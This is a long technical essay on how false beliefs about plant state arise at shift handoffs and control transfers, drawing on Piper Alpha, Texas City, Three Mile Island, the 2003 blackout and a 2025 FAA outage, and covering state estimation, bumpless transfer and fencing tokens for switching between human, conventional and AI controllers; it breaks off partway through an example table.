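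These explanations could each be partly true. A fault in the fibre could have pushed traffic onto the copper line, where an unsuitable setting produced more messages than the older routers could handle. WPXI reports that 68 routers of the same model were already running. If many of them had the same setting without causing a flood of messages, something else must have contributed at El Dorado, possibly the fibre fault. The accounts still differ on what would have prevented the failure. If Bedford is right, testing the line before continuing would probably have prevented it. If the placement of the routers was the main problem, a technician could have tested the line, found no fault and still created a hazard by installing the router.

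Bedford's findings come from a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating in early December. His statement about what the technician knew is also second-hand, since The Straits Times reports that the FAA has been unable to interview the technician. Duffy says L3Harris has withheld its logs, but L3Harris says it gave full access and that FAA officials began reading them on 14 November. On 2 December, Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and audit the FAA's oversight of it. Marsh (2026) had already questioned that oversight in *Sources dispute FAA's account of oversight before nationwide ground stop*. All the parties have a stake in the outcome, and Duffy is also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system.

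Whichever account is right, Duffy's department held one false belief about the site. When a senator asked why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy answered that his department had regarded El Dorado as a very remote site with little or no effect on national airspace. The FAA has usually allowed such work at remote sites during the day, while maintenance at major control facilities generally happens at night. The schedule reflected the site's remote location, even though the router's effects depended on its connections to the rest of the network.

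In 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor caused hundreds of delays and cancellations, and the FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had also failed. In 2023, a contractor working on the FAA's database of notices to pilots accidentally deleted files, which led to a 90-minute ground stop and disrupted 11,000 flights. In Dallas in 2025, damage to two fibre cables affected both the main and backup data paths. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports the FAA's view that L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked.

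### What happened to the missing information

In the two older accidents, information went missing in different ways. The table lists five facts that somebody needed, with an assessment of whether a full and honest conversation with the previous controller would have supplied them.

| Fact | What happened to it | Would a good briefing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A's relief valve was missing | Staff recorded it on a permit, which did not reach the night crew | Yes, if maintenance staff took part |
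| Pipes and heat exchangers at Texas City were already full | The night lead operator did not record it clearly | Yes |
| The tower's level transmitter was inaccurate | Operators reported it, but the start-up crew did not know | Yes, if it covered postponed repairs |
| The tower's second alarm had failed | Nobody noticed | No |
| The fibre line at El Dorado was faulty | The technician apparently did not know | Only if somebody had found the fault earlier |

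Piper Alpha is the clearest case of people recording information but not passing it on. If the maintenance supervisor never told the day operators about the valve, they could not have mentioned it at the shift change. The decisive gap was between maintenance and operations, so a better conversation between the two crews of operators would not necessarily have closed it. The same could happen at the pumping station if the day operator briefed the night operator carefully, but the contractor had already gone home without mentioning valve B.

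No briefing could have revealed the failed alarm at Texas City, because the night lead operator himself believed the alarms were in order. An alarm is silent both when the level is safe and when its switch is broken, so only a test could have revealed the fault. Misleading or missing indications also contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the North American blackout of 2003.

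El Dorado may be an example of a state that somebody assumed had not changed, depending on when the fibre fault developed. If the line failed between 21 October and 13 November, the technician returned with an out-of-date picture of it. If the fault already existed in October, it may have caused the first installation attempt to fail. In that case the technician had a warning, because an unexplained installation failure is evidence that something in the system is not as expected. Either way, nobody could have briefed him on the gap, because by Bedford's account he was resuming his own unfinished job.

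Trying a second router from the same batch, or trying again with the same settings, would not have revealed a bad line. In all three accidents, the useful evidence was outside the equipment people were working on. It was one floor above the pump, in the flow of liquid into the tower, and probably in the cable connected to the router.

### How much did the handoffs contribute?

The energy secretary told the British Parliament that Cullen had found the underlying causes of the Piper Alpha disaster to be failures of communication and weaknesses in management control (Hansard, 1990). HSE more cautiously calls the shift change itself one of many factors.

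The missing valve helps explain the first explosion, but other failures contributed to the 167 deaths. Operators had switched the platform's fire pumps to manual to keep divers from being sucked into the water intakes, and smoke and flames kept anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. The pumps might have had limited effect anyway, because tests two months earlier had found about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit area blocked. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, and some flowed back to Piper Alpha and fed a fire beneath the gas pipes. Macleod and Richardson think stopping this oil would probably have made a difference. At least 81 men died in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for instructions. Cullen believed an order to escape by any means might have saved many of them.

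The failed handoff had its own causes. A worker had died on the platform in 1987 in an accident that exposed weaknesses in the permits and shift handoffs. Occidental was convicted over the death but did not substantially improve the permit system. Maintenance staff were supposed to inspect the site and close permits together with operators, but this fell during the operators' busy shift change, so it became common to leave the forms on a desk instead. Because people had little time to follow the procedure, better individual memory would have done little to fix the problem.

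At Texas City, the tower held 4 metres of liquid when the day operator took over and 48 metres shortly before the explosion. Almost all the excess went in after the handoff, into a system whose outlet he knew he had shut. A complete log entry might have changed what he expected, but the transmitter and the second alarm would still have been faulty. The Chemical Safety Board lists the poor handoff as one contributor among many and notes that BP had no requirement for how operating crews should conduct handoffs.

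The Board's other findings concern decisions managers had made years earlier. BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had cut budgets while equipment was in disrepair. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to 8, and the operators were probably tired after 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The drum that received the overflow had no flare to burn off escaping vapour safely. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary offices, some of which stood 37 metres from the drum. Putting the offices elsewhere could have saved those lives even if the tower had overflowed in the same way.

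BP argued after the accident that following the start-up procedure would have prevented it. BP was probably right, because the procedure called for an open exit valve and a lower level. The Board replied that most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the procedure and that managers had tolerated this. The operators had repeatedly seen high levels and pressure surges end without disaster, so they had come to believe the practice was safe, although nobody had checked how close the tower had come to overflowing.

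It is too early to divide responsibility for the ground stop. Even if the technician's false belief started the flood, it does not explain why one router could disrupt 17 control centres or why finding that router took hours. Bedford told Congress that the episode had exposed a design flaw. If the network had automatically isolated the router, the same mistake would have caused only a local fault.

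The evidence indicates that at Piper Alpha and Texas City, an undetected false belief about the state of the plant started or sustained the accident sequence, and a poor handoff helped to create or maintain that belief. The amount of harm depended mostly on the remaining barriers, such as working alarms, fire pumps and the distance between people and the hazard.

### Do accidents cluster at shift changes?

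Investigators have described many accidents that involved a bad shift handoff, but these accounts do not establish how much more dangerous the hours around a shift change are. HSE states that most accidents caused by failed communication at shift handoffs involved planned maintenance. One of its examples is the 1983 accidental discharge of highly radioactive liquid into the sea from the Sellafield nuclear site. HSE gives no rate, and its finding covers only accidents already attributed to bad handoffs, so it does not show how common such accidents are.

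HPOG's *Human Factors* summarises research by HSE on shift handoffs at 16 offshore companies. Some did little or no monitoring of their handoffs, and some had had accidents involving misunderstandings about maintenance or the status of the plant. This suggests that other operators had weaknesses like Piper Alpha's. The summary does not include the number of handoffs that took place without harm, which would be needed to calculate the risk.

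EHS Today's *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents* makes the far bolder claim that half of all incidents in the process industry are related to communication errors at shift handoffs. "Related to" could mean anything from a decisive error to an incomplete log found afterwards. Investigators who examine a serious accident closely are likely to find some flaw in the previous handoff, but they would probably also find flaws in the handoffs before many uneventful shifts. The figure would be much more informative if compared with the share of uneventful shifts that began with an equally poor handoff.

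Counting the accidents that happen soon after a handoff could show no cluster even if bad handoffs caused many accidents, because a false belief can stay harmless until somebody acts on it. In a plant with two shift changes a day, the first hour after each change makes up about 8 per cent of the day, so a much larger share of accidents in those hours would suggest extra risk. Such a count would include the 2006 drone crash near Nogales, Arizona, which came soon after a switch between control consoles. It would miss the Texas City explosion, which came about seven hours after the day operator took over. Piper Alpha's missing valve also did no harm until pump B failed later in the night.

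Better numbers exist for start-ups. In 1996, Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during a start-up than in normal running. The Chemical Safety Board also cites an industry estimate of five times. Start-ups involve unusual conditions, more manual work and equipment that has just come back from maintenance, so neither figure isolates the effect of a handoff. But both suggest that a shift change halfway through a start-up, as at Texas City, deserves more checking than one during steady operation.

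## How can anyone know the true state of a plant?

Control-room staff rarely see the equipment they are running. At the pumping station, a sensor measures water pressure at the bottom of the tank, its electronics convert the pressure into a depth, a radio link carries the number to the control room, and software draws a bar on a screen. A fault at any step can leave the bar looking normal, so the display is only evidence about the tank, and that evidence can be strong or weak.

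The strength of a display reading as evidence depends on how the display would look if the tank were in a different state. If a level bar would show 80 per cent whether the tank was full or half empty, the operator learns nothing from it. The level transmitter at Texas City became useless in this way once the liquid passed 2.7 metres. A valve light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had the same defect from the day it was installed.

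### Three Mile Island, 1979

In the plant's reactor, water carried heat away from the uranium fuel in the core, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, maintained the pressure, and a relief valve on top opened if it climbed too high. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut itself down after eight seconds. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

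A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light depended only on the command, so it would have looked the same whether the valve was open or shut. It had been installed in response to an incident a year earlier, when the same valve stuck open. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes of the accident and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

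The operators also had no instrument for the water level in the core, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US nuclear regulator. They judged it by the level in the pressuriser. Between five and six minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressuriser. The pressuriser level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. They had already cut the emergency water supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had not cut it, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

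Other instruments gave better evidence. The pressure was falling while the water temperature held steady, which pointed to a leak. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F (about 140°C), and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But that pipe had been running at nearly 200°F for some time because of a small leak, so the shift supervisor attributed the high reading to leftover heat. An alarm at 4:11 signalled water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. More than 100 alarms had gone off by then, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind.

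After 2 hours and 22 minutes, somebody shut a second valve in the same line and stopped the leak. One operator testified that the idea came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also that the crew shut the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. By then they had let the core overheat, and the accident damaged about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. With a light connected to the leaking valve itself, the crew would probably have ended the accident within minutes. They could in principle have recognised the leak from the other readings, but their training had not prepared them to.

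### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread to an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program at the utility FirstEnergy had stalled about two hours earlier, shortly after 14:14, while processing a single event. The operators didn't realise they had lost their alarms, so they kept assuming that no alarms meant nothing had changed.

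At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and a backup server automatically took over its programs. The alarm program was still stalled after the transfer, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurements. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, but it produced no alarms. The IT staff did not ask the control room whether alarms had returned, and first heard of the problem from an operator at 15:42.

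Most of FirstEnergy's field measurements were still valid and arriving. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, and operators could have found the open breakers by searching through their many screens. Earlier, at 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP had called to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator judged this independent report against an alarm and logging system that had stopped working, found no matching entry, and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

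MISO, the organisation overseeing reliability in the region, should have provided a second check. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across a grid into one consistent picture. Another program used this picture to calculate what would happen if a further line failed. At about 12:15, the estimator's results differed too much from the measurements. While investigating, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He found that the model still listed a line as in service when it was out, corrected the error and got a good result at 13:00, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

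Colleagues noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because its model had not been updated to show that another line had disconnected at 14:02. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes looking for a solution on that assumption, until the operator telephoned the organisation responsible for the line. The estimator was fully automatic again at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to spread rapidly.

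The Task Force concluded that MISO could not give early warnings without the estimator, which MISO still regarded as under development. But a warning might not have been enough. Once the second of FirstEnergy's lines had gone out of service, the only effective way to relieve the third was to cut off a significant number of customers around Cleveland. The combined failure was serious because FirstEnergy had data but no alarms, and MISO lacked the analysis that could have shown the danger.

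NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports an analysis of 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019 in which part of a control-room system was lost. Companies reported these events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher, but the count does not show how many caused harm. NERC's standard *TOP-010-1(i)* requires a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), the monitor must keep working even if the alarm processor stalls. One example is a monitor that checks for a "heartbeat", a signal that a working program sends at regular intervals. If the heartbeat stops, the operators know that they can no longer take a lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong.

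### Which states can the instruments reveal?

Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its state from the available measurements. Suppose the pumping station's tank has flow meters on its inlet and outlet pipes but no level gauge. The operator can calculate how fast the level is changing but not the level itself, because a nearly empty tank and a nearly full one can have the same flows. With a gauge but no flow meters, the operator can calculate the difference between inflow and outflow, but not either flow alone.

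At Three Mile Island, operators could not tell from the pressuriser level alone whether the core was full or boiling dry. They could have ruled out a full core by considering the pressure and temperature together. Observability depends on the physics and the instruments, and it does not guarantee that a busy crew will work out the plant's state in time.

Engineers can test a grid for observability with a matrix called *H*, which has a row for every measurement and a column for every unknown. Each entry is the change in a measurement when one unknown changes slightly. In *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026), the condition for observability is that *H* has full column rank, meaning that any small change in the unknowns, alone or in combination, changes at least one measurement. Otherwise, the grid could drift into a different state without changing any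 measurement.

A grid with exactly as many measurements as unknowns may be observable, but its operators cannot detect a faulty instrument, because some state will normally fit even false readings perfectly. To do so, they need redundancy, meaning more measurements than unknowns.

### A tank that should be filling

At the pumping station, the tank has vertical sides and a surface area of 500 square metres. For an hour, the meters show 0.30 cubic metres a second flowing in and 0.25 flowing out. The level should therefore rise by

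$$\frac{(0.30-0.25)\times 3600}{500}=0.36\ \text{metres}.$$

The level gauge has not moved. Before concluding that something is wrong, the operator needs to know how large a gap ordinary measurement errors could produce. Each gauge reading has a standard error, or typical error, of 0.05 metres, and the comparison uses two readings, one at each end of the hour. Each flow meter has a typical error of 2 per cent that stays constant through the hour, so averaging its readings does not help. Over an hour, 2 per cent of the inflow adds up to 0.043 metres of water in the tank, and 2 per cent of the outflow to 0.036 metres. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

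$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2+0.043^2+0.036^2}\approx 0.09\ \text{metres}.$$

The gap of 0.36 metres is about four times this. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 15,000 comparisons. Some instrument is almost certainly wrong, unless water is leaving by an unmetered route.

The calculation does not identify the fault. The gauge may have stuck while the tank filled. The true inflow may be 0.25, with the meter reading a fifth too high, or the true outflow may be 0.30, with the meter reading a sixth too low. Or all three instruments may be right, with 50 litres a second escaping through a burst pipe. The right response depends on the cause, because an operator who trusts a stuck gauge may let the tank overflow, and one who dismisses a working gauge may miss a leak.

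The length of the comparison also matters. After only ten minutes, the expected rise would be 0.06 metres, less than the combined error of 0.07 metres. Someone who took over the station and compared the instruments for that long would have no good reason to suspect a fault.

### Fitting all the readings at once

State estimation extends this comparison to hundreds or thousands of instruments. The usual method, weighted least squares, finds the state that best fits all the measurements together:

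$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\left(z_i-h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The state *x* is a list of unknowns. In a power grid, these are the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus, a point where lines and equipment connect. There are *m* measurements, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is the reading of instrument *i*. The function *h<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the reading a perfect instrument would show if the state were *x*, according to the physics of the grid and a model of which lines are in service. The instrument's standard error is *σ<sub>i</sub>*, and dividing by its square gives accurate instruments more weight. "Arg min" means the value of *x* that minimizes the sum, and this value is the estimate, *x̂*.

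A residual is the difference between a reading and the value that fits the estimate, *r<sub>i</sub>* = *z<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>i</sub>(x̂)*. If the instruments are sound and the model is correct, residuals should be about as large as ordinary errors allow. One test uses the weighted sum of squared residuals, which should approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of unknowns (*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, 2026). An unusually large sum suggests bad data somewhere.

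To find the bad reading, engineers divide each residual by its own standard error, which is smaller than the instrument's because the fit shifts towards every reading, including a false one. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) describes comparing the largest normalised residual with a threshold based on three standard errors. The open-source software *JuliaGrid* (2025) removes the reading with the largest normalised residual if that residual reaches the chosen threshold.

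At the pumping station, the unknown is the rise in the level over the hour. With one gauge and one pair of flow meters, there are two measurements of it. Both normalised residuals come out at 4.0, one negative and one positive, so neither source stands out. But the tank has a second level gauge, and suppose it shows a rise of 0.35 metres. The best fit to all three sources is then a rise of 0.26 metres:

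| Source | Measured rise | Standard error | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gauge | 0.00 m | 0.071 m | −0.26 m | −4.3 |
| Second gauge | 0.35 m | 0.071 m | +0.09 m | +1.6 |
| Flow meters | 0.36 m | 0.056 m | +0.10 m | +2.5 |

The weighted sum is about 18. With three measurements and one unknown, it would exceed 9.2 by chance only once in a hundred times. The first gauge has the largest normalised residual, well over three. Removing that gauge changes the estimate from 0.26 to 0.36 metres, and the remaining sources agree almost exactly. The original estimate matched none of the sources, so an operator who saw it without the residuals would have had a precise but wrong estimate of the tank's state.

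### When the readings agree and are wrong

The method relies on instruments failing independently. If both gauges draw water through the same small pipe and it blocks, neither will show a rise. The flow meters then have the largest normalised residual, 4.8, although only they are correct. An engineer following the procedure would discard them, leaving two gauges that agree perfectly on a false level. The number of instruments matters less than whether one fault could affect several of them.

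Stale readings cause a similar error. If the radio link drops and the screen keeps the last value, the operator sees a steady level, just as they would if the gauge were stuck or the tank were in balance. FirstEnergy's flat chart lines were stale readings, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed them. A timestamp helps if it records when the sensor took the measurement, but it can mislead if it records when the screen last refreshed.

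Equipment without a meter can be in the wrong state without affecting any calculation. When valve B was shut but the screen showed it open, the tank's inflow, outflow and level would still have been consistent, because the calculation is the same whichever pipe the water uses.

The model can also stop matching the plant. If the contractor opens a connection to a second tank of the same size, the water spreads over 1,000 square metres and the level rises by only 0.18 metres. An operator who does not know about the connection will see that the gauge and the model disagree, and may blame the gauge even though it is working. MISO's estimator failed because its model included lines that were no longer in service. Large residuals indicated that something was wrong, but only a telephone call settled whether the second line was running.

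Small residuals are weaker evidence that readings are accurate when somebody may have tampered with the data. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) examines why residual-based tests can miss false readings that obey the grid's physics.

Some researchers now train neural networks to estimate the state. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) applies one to grids that have too few phasor measurement units, which are fast and precise sensors, to be observable from those sensors alone. The estimates must therefore depend partly on patterns in the training data, which is a weakness if the grid enters an unfamiliar state. When the researchers corrupted between 10 and 50 per cent of the inputs in a test on a standard 118-bus model grid, the network's errors grew considerably. Errors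 stayed low when a separate statistical test found and corrected the bad readings before they reached the network. The researchers introduced these faults themselves, so the result does not show how the network would perform in an unanticipated failure, such as a line missing from the model.

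## How is control switched safely from one controller to another?

On 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B aircraft was patrolling the Arizona border when switching control from one console to another shut off its engine. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US transport accident investigator, describes how the consoles were used. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from a console at an army airfield. Beside the pilot, a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from a nearly identical console, which could also be used to fly the aircraft.

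On the console used to fly the aircraft, a lever opened the engine's fuel valve in its forward position and closed it in its middle position. On the other console, the corresponding lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the second console without following the checklist, which required him to match the levers first. The second console's lever was in the middle, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

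The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the camera console did not normally show engine data. Another screen listed warnings in no order of priority, and every fault had the same alarm tone. Without its engine, the aircraft ran on battery power and switched off its satellite link to save electricity. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too, so he started the procedure for a lost radio link. The aircraft sank out of radio range and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working. If the pilot had quickly recognised that the engine had failed, he should have been able to restart it.

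Carrigan, Long and colleagues add in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that the automatic restart system needed the satellite link that the aircraft had just switched off. The checklist also required both operators to stay seated in case control had to go back, but the camera operator had left. An instructor who arrived after the pilot telephoned for help saw almost at once that the levers were set incorrectly.

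A similar incident had occurred in July 2004, when the engine of a closely related Coast Guard aircraft shut down after its crew switched operating positions, but that crew restarted it. A proposal made after the 2006 crash called for an interlock that would block a transfer while the levers' positions did not match. In October 2007 the NTSB still could not assess it, because the border agency and General Atomics had not released the design details. Carrigan and colleagues also favour a warning and a lockout, because they think designers should expect operators to make mistakes.

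An interlock that compares the two consoles could block the transfer just when the pilot needs it, because a frozen console may report old lever positions or none. Comparing the second console's levers with the position of the aircraft's fuel valve instead would avoid this problem.

### Matching the output at the switch

The idle lever at Nogales was a stored setting that affected the engine only once control passed to its console. Conventional automatic controllers have stored settings that can do the same. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of over 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97 per cent of regulatory controllers used a method called PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. The common PI version leaves out the derivative part:

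$$u = K_p e + I$$

Here *u* is the command and *e* is the error, the setpoint minus the measured value. The gain *K<sub>p</sub>* determines how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. The integral term *I* is a running total of past errors, which lets the controller reach the command that brings the error to zero.

Suppose the pumping station's fallback is a PI controller with a gain of 2, and the operator has been running the pump by hand at 70 per cent of full speed. The tank is 75 per cent full and the setpoint is 80 per cent, so the error is 5 points. If the integral term is still 40 from the last time the controller ran, its output when the operator switches to automatic is 2 × 5 + 40 = 50. The pump drops from 70 to 50 per cent at once, although the tank level has not changed, and the sudden change in flow may send a pressure wave along the pipe.

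Bumpless transfer means switching controllers without a jump in the command. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* sets the stored term to the manual output minus the gain times the error. At the station, that is 70 − 2 × 5 = 60. The controller's first command is then 2 × 5 + 60 = 70, so the pump stays at the same speed.

Engineers can apply the rule at the moment of the switch or have the controller track the manual output continuously. For continuous tracking, Åström and Murray describe a feedback loop that adjusts the integral term until the controller's output matches the operator's. The match is slightly off while an error remains. For example, if the loop's tracking gain is ten times the integral gain, a steady error of 5 points leaves the controller's output at 70.5, and the pump speed changes by half a point at the switch.

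The same loop also prevents integral windup, a problem caused by the speed cap. While the pump is held at 70 per cent and the tank is below its setpoint, the integral term keeps growing even though the pump cannot go faster. If the term grows by one point a minute for half an hour, it reaches 90. The pump then stays at 70 per cent after the tank reaches its setpoint, because the controller is still calculating a speed above the cap. Even with the level two points too high, the integral term would take another 40 minutes to fall far enough for the pump to slow down. The loop prevents this by feeding the difference between the calculated and permitted commands back into the integral term.

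Engineers use "bumpless" in different senses. Brian Hrankowsky, the engineer whose question McMillan was answering, estimated that 99 per cent of the usage in his plants included resetting the setpoint to the current measurement. At the station, this would change the setpoint from 80 to 75. The controller would hold the tank at 75 until somebody intervened, so the next operator could inherit a setpoint that nobody had chosen. McMillan treats this reset as optional and says the transfer should be smooth whatever the setpoint is.

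Other controllers need variations on the rule. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that adjusts a separate bias term when integral control is not in use. If an engineer disables that adjustment, the transfer is no longer bumpless. In *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025), two controllers with more complicated internal states run in parallel. At the switch, software sets the incoming controller's state so that its hypothetical recent inputs and outputs match the real ones as closely as possible.

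A bumpless transfer preserves the current command, even if that command is wrong. If the operator should have slowed the pump an hour ago, the new controller will start by running it too fast. The command may also differ from what the pump is actually doing. If a fault has the pump running at 60 per cent despite a command of 70, a controller that starts at 70 matches the command but not the pump's actual speed.

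### When the new controller is a neural network

A neural network may have no integral term to set. The simplest design calculates each command from the current measurements and stores nothing between commands. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such a network on a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. The network received the plasma's height and output a voltage between −180 and 180 volts for the coil that moves the plasma up or down. If a conventional controller were applying 40 volts and the network calculated 10 from the same measurement, the voltage would drop by 30 at the switch. Engineers could retrain the network to remove the difference, but this would also change its behaviour in other conditions.

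In more than ten plasma runs, the network took over from the conventional controller for a fixed period and kept the plasma stable. In the seven runs where the researchers compared the two controllers, both typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target, and the network used less voltage. A fixed period guarantees that control goes back, whatever condition the plant is in by then. In one run, the network was still in control while the plasma current ramped down, and the plasma began to drift and oscillate. The conventional controller resumed on schedule with the plasma already oscillating, and the plasma then moved a long way from its target. The researchers do not count this movement against the network, since it happened outside the test period.

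Some networks allow a smooth start. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, 2026) shows that a PID controller is mathematically a small neural network with a memory. A learned correction added to a tuned PID controller can start at zero, so the first command is exactly what the PID controller would have sent. The improvement from learning was modest, and none of the tests starting from a generic PID controller reached the target of 5 per cent. Xing and colleagues added a separate integral term to their network to correct lasting errors, which cut one measure of tracking error by more than three-quarters in a simulation. If engineers add such a term directly to the network's output, they can set its value when control switches, as they would in a PI controller.

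Otherwise, they can run the new controller in parallel before giving it control. At the station, the AI system would calculate pump speeds while the operator still chose them. If it calculated 55 per cent while the pump was running at 70, the operator would know before switching that the speed would drop by 15 points, and could look for the reason. An interlock could block the transfer until the two figures were within a few points of each other, as the proposed Predator interlock would have done with the levers.

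*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses a version of this called "advisor mode", which replays plant records. At each step, the new controller receives a real past state and proposes an action, and the replay then moves on to what happened next. This exposes the controller to real conditions without risk. But the proposals never affect the plant, so the replay cannot show where a long series of them would lead. Luo and colleagues had a related problem with the records from their chiller plants. The old rules had repeated many of the same actions, and models trained on those records often predicted well while ignoring the actions. Good predictions on the old controller's data were therefore poor evidence that the AI system had learned the effects of its own actions.

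Another method is to limit how fast the command can change. A limit of one point a minute would spread the drop from 70 to 55 per cent over 15 minutes. The learned controller in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) smooths its commands in a similar way, because each action it carries out is a weighted mix of its recent ones. Such limits slow down good commands as well as bad ones. If pipe A burst, the pump would take 70 minutes to stop, so emergency shutdowns need to bypass the limit.

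Engineers can also blend the two outputs:

$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_{\text{old}} + \sigma\,u_{\text{new}}$$

The weight *σ* rises from 0 to 1 during the transfer. *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026) tested this on a humanoid robot that rearranges boxes using several controllers in turn. Replacing each abrupt switch with a ten-step blend raised the share of completed tasks from 16–21 per cent to 32–38 per cent, depending on the controllers' training. A design that used one shared controller throughout completed 47 per cent, so abrupt switching explained much of the difference between the two designs, but not all of it.

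Blending two commands can produce one that is worse than either. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that conflicting commands can cancel out or make a system settle in an unintended state. At the station, the old controller might send all the water through pipe A, and the new one might send it all through pipe B. Halfway through the blend, both valves would be half shut, which neither controller had commanded.

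Repeated switching is another risk. In an industrial energy system described in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), the AI system resumes control once a fallback has brought the temperature back into range. If the AI system's own commands had pushed the temperature out of range, the cycle could repeat indefinitely. *Learning Direct Control from Optimization for Dynamic Target Tracking* (2026) describes a lock that keeps the conventional controller active for a minimum time. The neural network then regains control only if a short prediction of its path passes a safety check.

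### Preventing two controllers, or none

A switch can also leave a system temporarily without a controller. In *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), an outside program had to take over a dancing robot from the manufacturer's walking controller. The robot's software allowed this only from a damped state, which left the motors without torque for roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. The researchers could not remove the gap, so they worked on making it harmless. At a pumping station, the gap could be much longer if the AI system released the pump when it called an operator who was away from the desk.

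To close this gap, the outgoing controller offers control but keeps it until the incoming one explicitly accepts. If the operator's acceptance never reaches the AI system, however, both will send commands. Asking for a confirmation of the acceptance doesn't solve the problem, because the confirmation can get lost too. A better solution is to keep one record of who has control in a place that every command must pass through, such as the pump's motor drive.

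The two sides also need to settle what happens to unfinished work. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 AI agent systems and distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its task. In either case, the designer must decide whether the agent should finish or abandon its current step, and how to reverse steps it has recently completed. For example, an agent that has shut valve A but not yet opened valve B should not stop there with the pump running.

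A crashed controller cannot offer control to anyone. Other parts of the system can detect the crash through missing heartbeats, but heartbeats can also go missing when the controller is working normally behind a broken network link. Kleppmann (2016) calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong". If the station waits for three missed heartbeats at ten-second intervals, it may go about half a minute without a controller. A shorter wait would reduce that gap but trigger more unnecessary takeovers.

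A lease is control authority that expires unless the controller renews it, so a crashed controller cannot keep authority forever. But a controller can freeze for longer than its lease and then carry on as though no time had passed. Kleppmann explains that some programs occasionally stop for several minutes while they clear unused data from memory. Checking the lease just before sending a command does not solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the command. Networks can also delay a command after a controller has sent it, by about 90 seconds in one incident at the software company GitHub. A clock that jumps forward can also end one controller's lease early and let a second controller take authority.

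Kleppmann's remedy is to number each grant of authority and have the equipment check the number. Programmers call this number a fencing token. In this example, which uses the numbers from his illustration, an AI agent is running the pump when the contractor reports a leak in pipe A:

| Time | What happens | Highest number the drive has recorded | Pump speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent receives number 33 with a 60-second lease | 33 | 55% |
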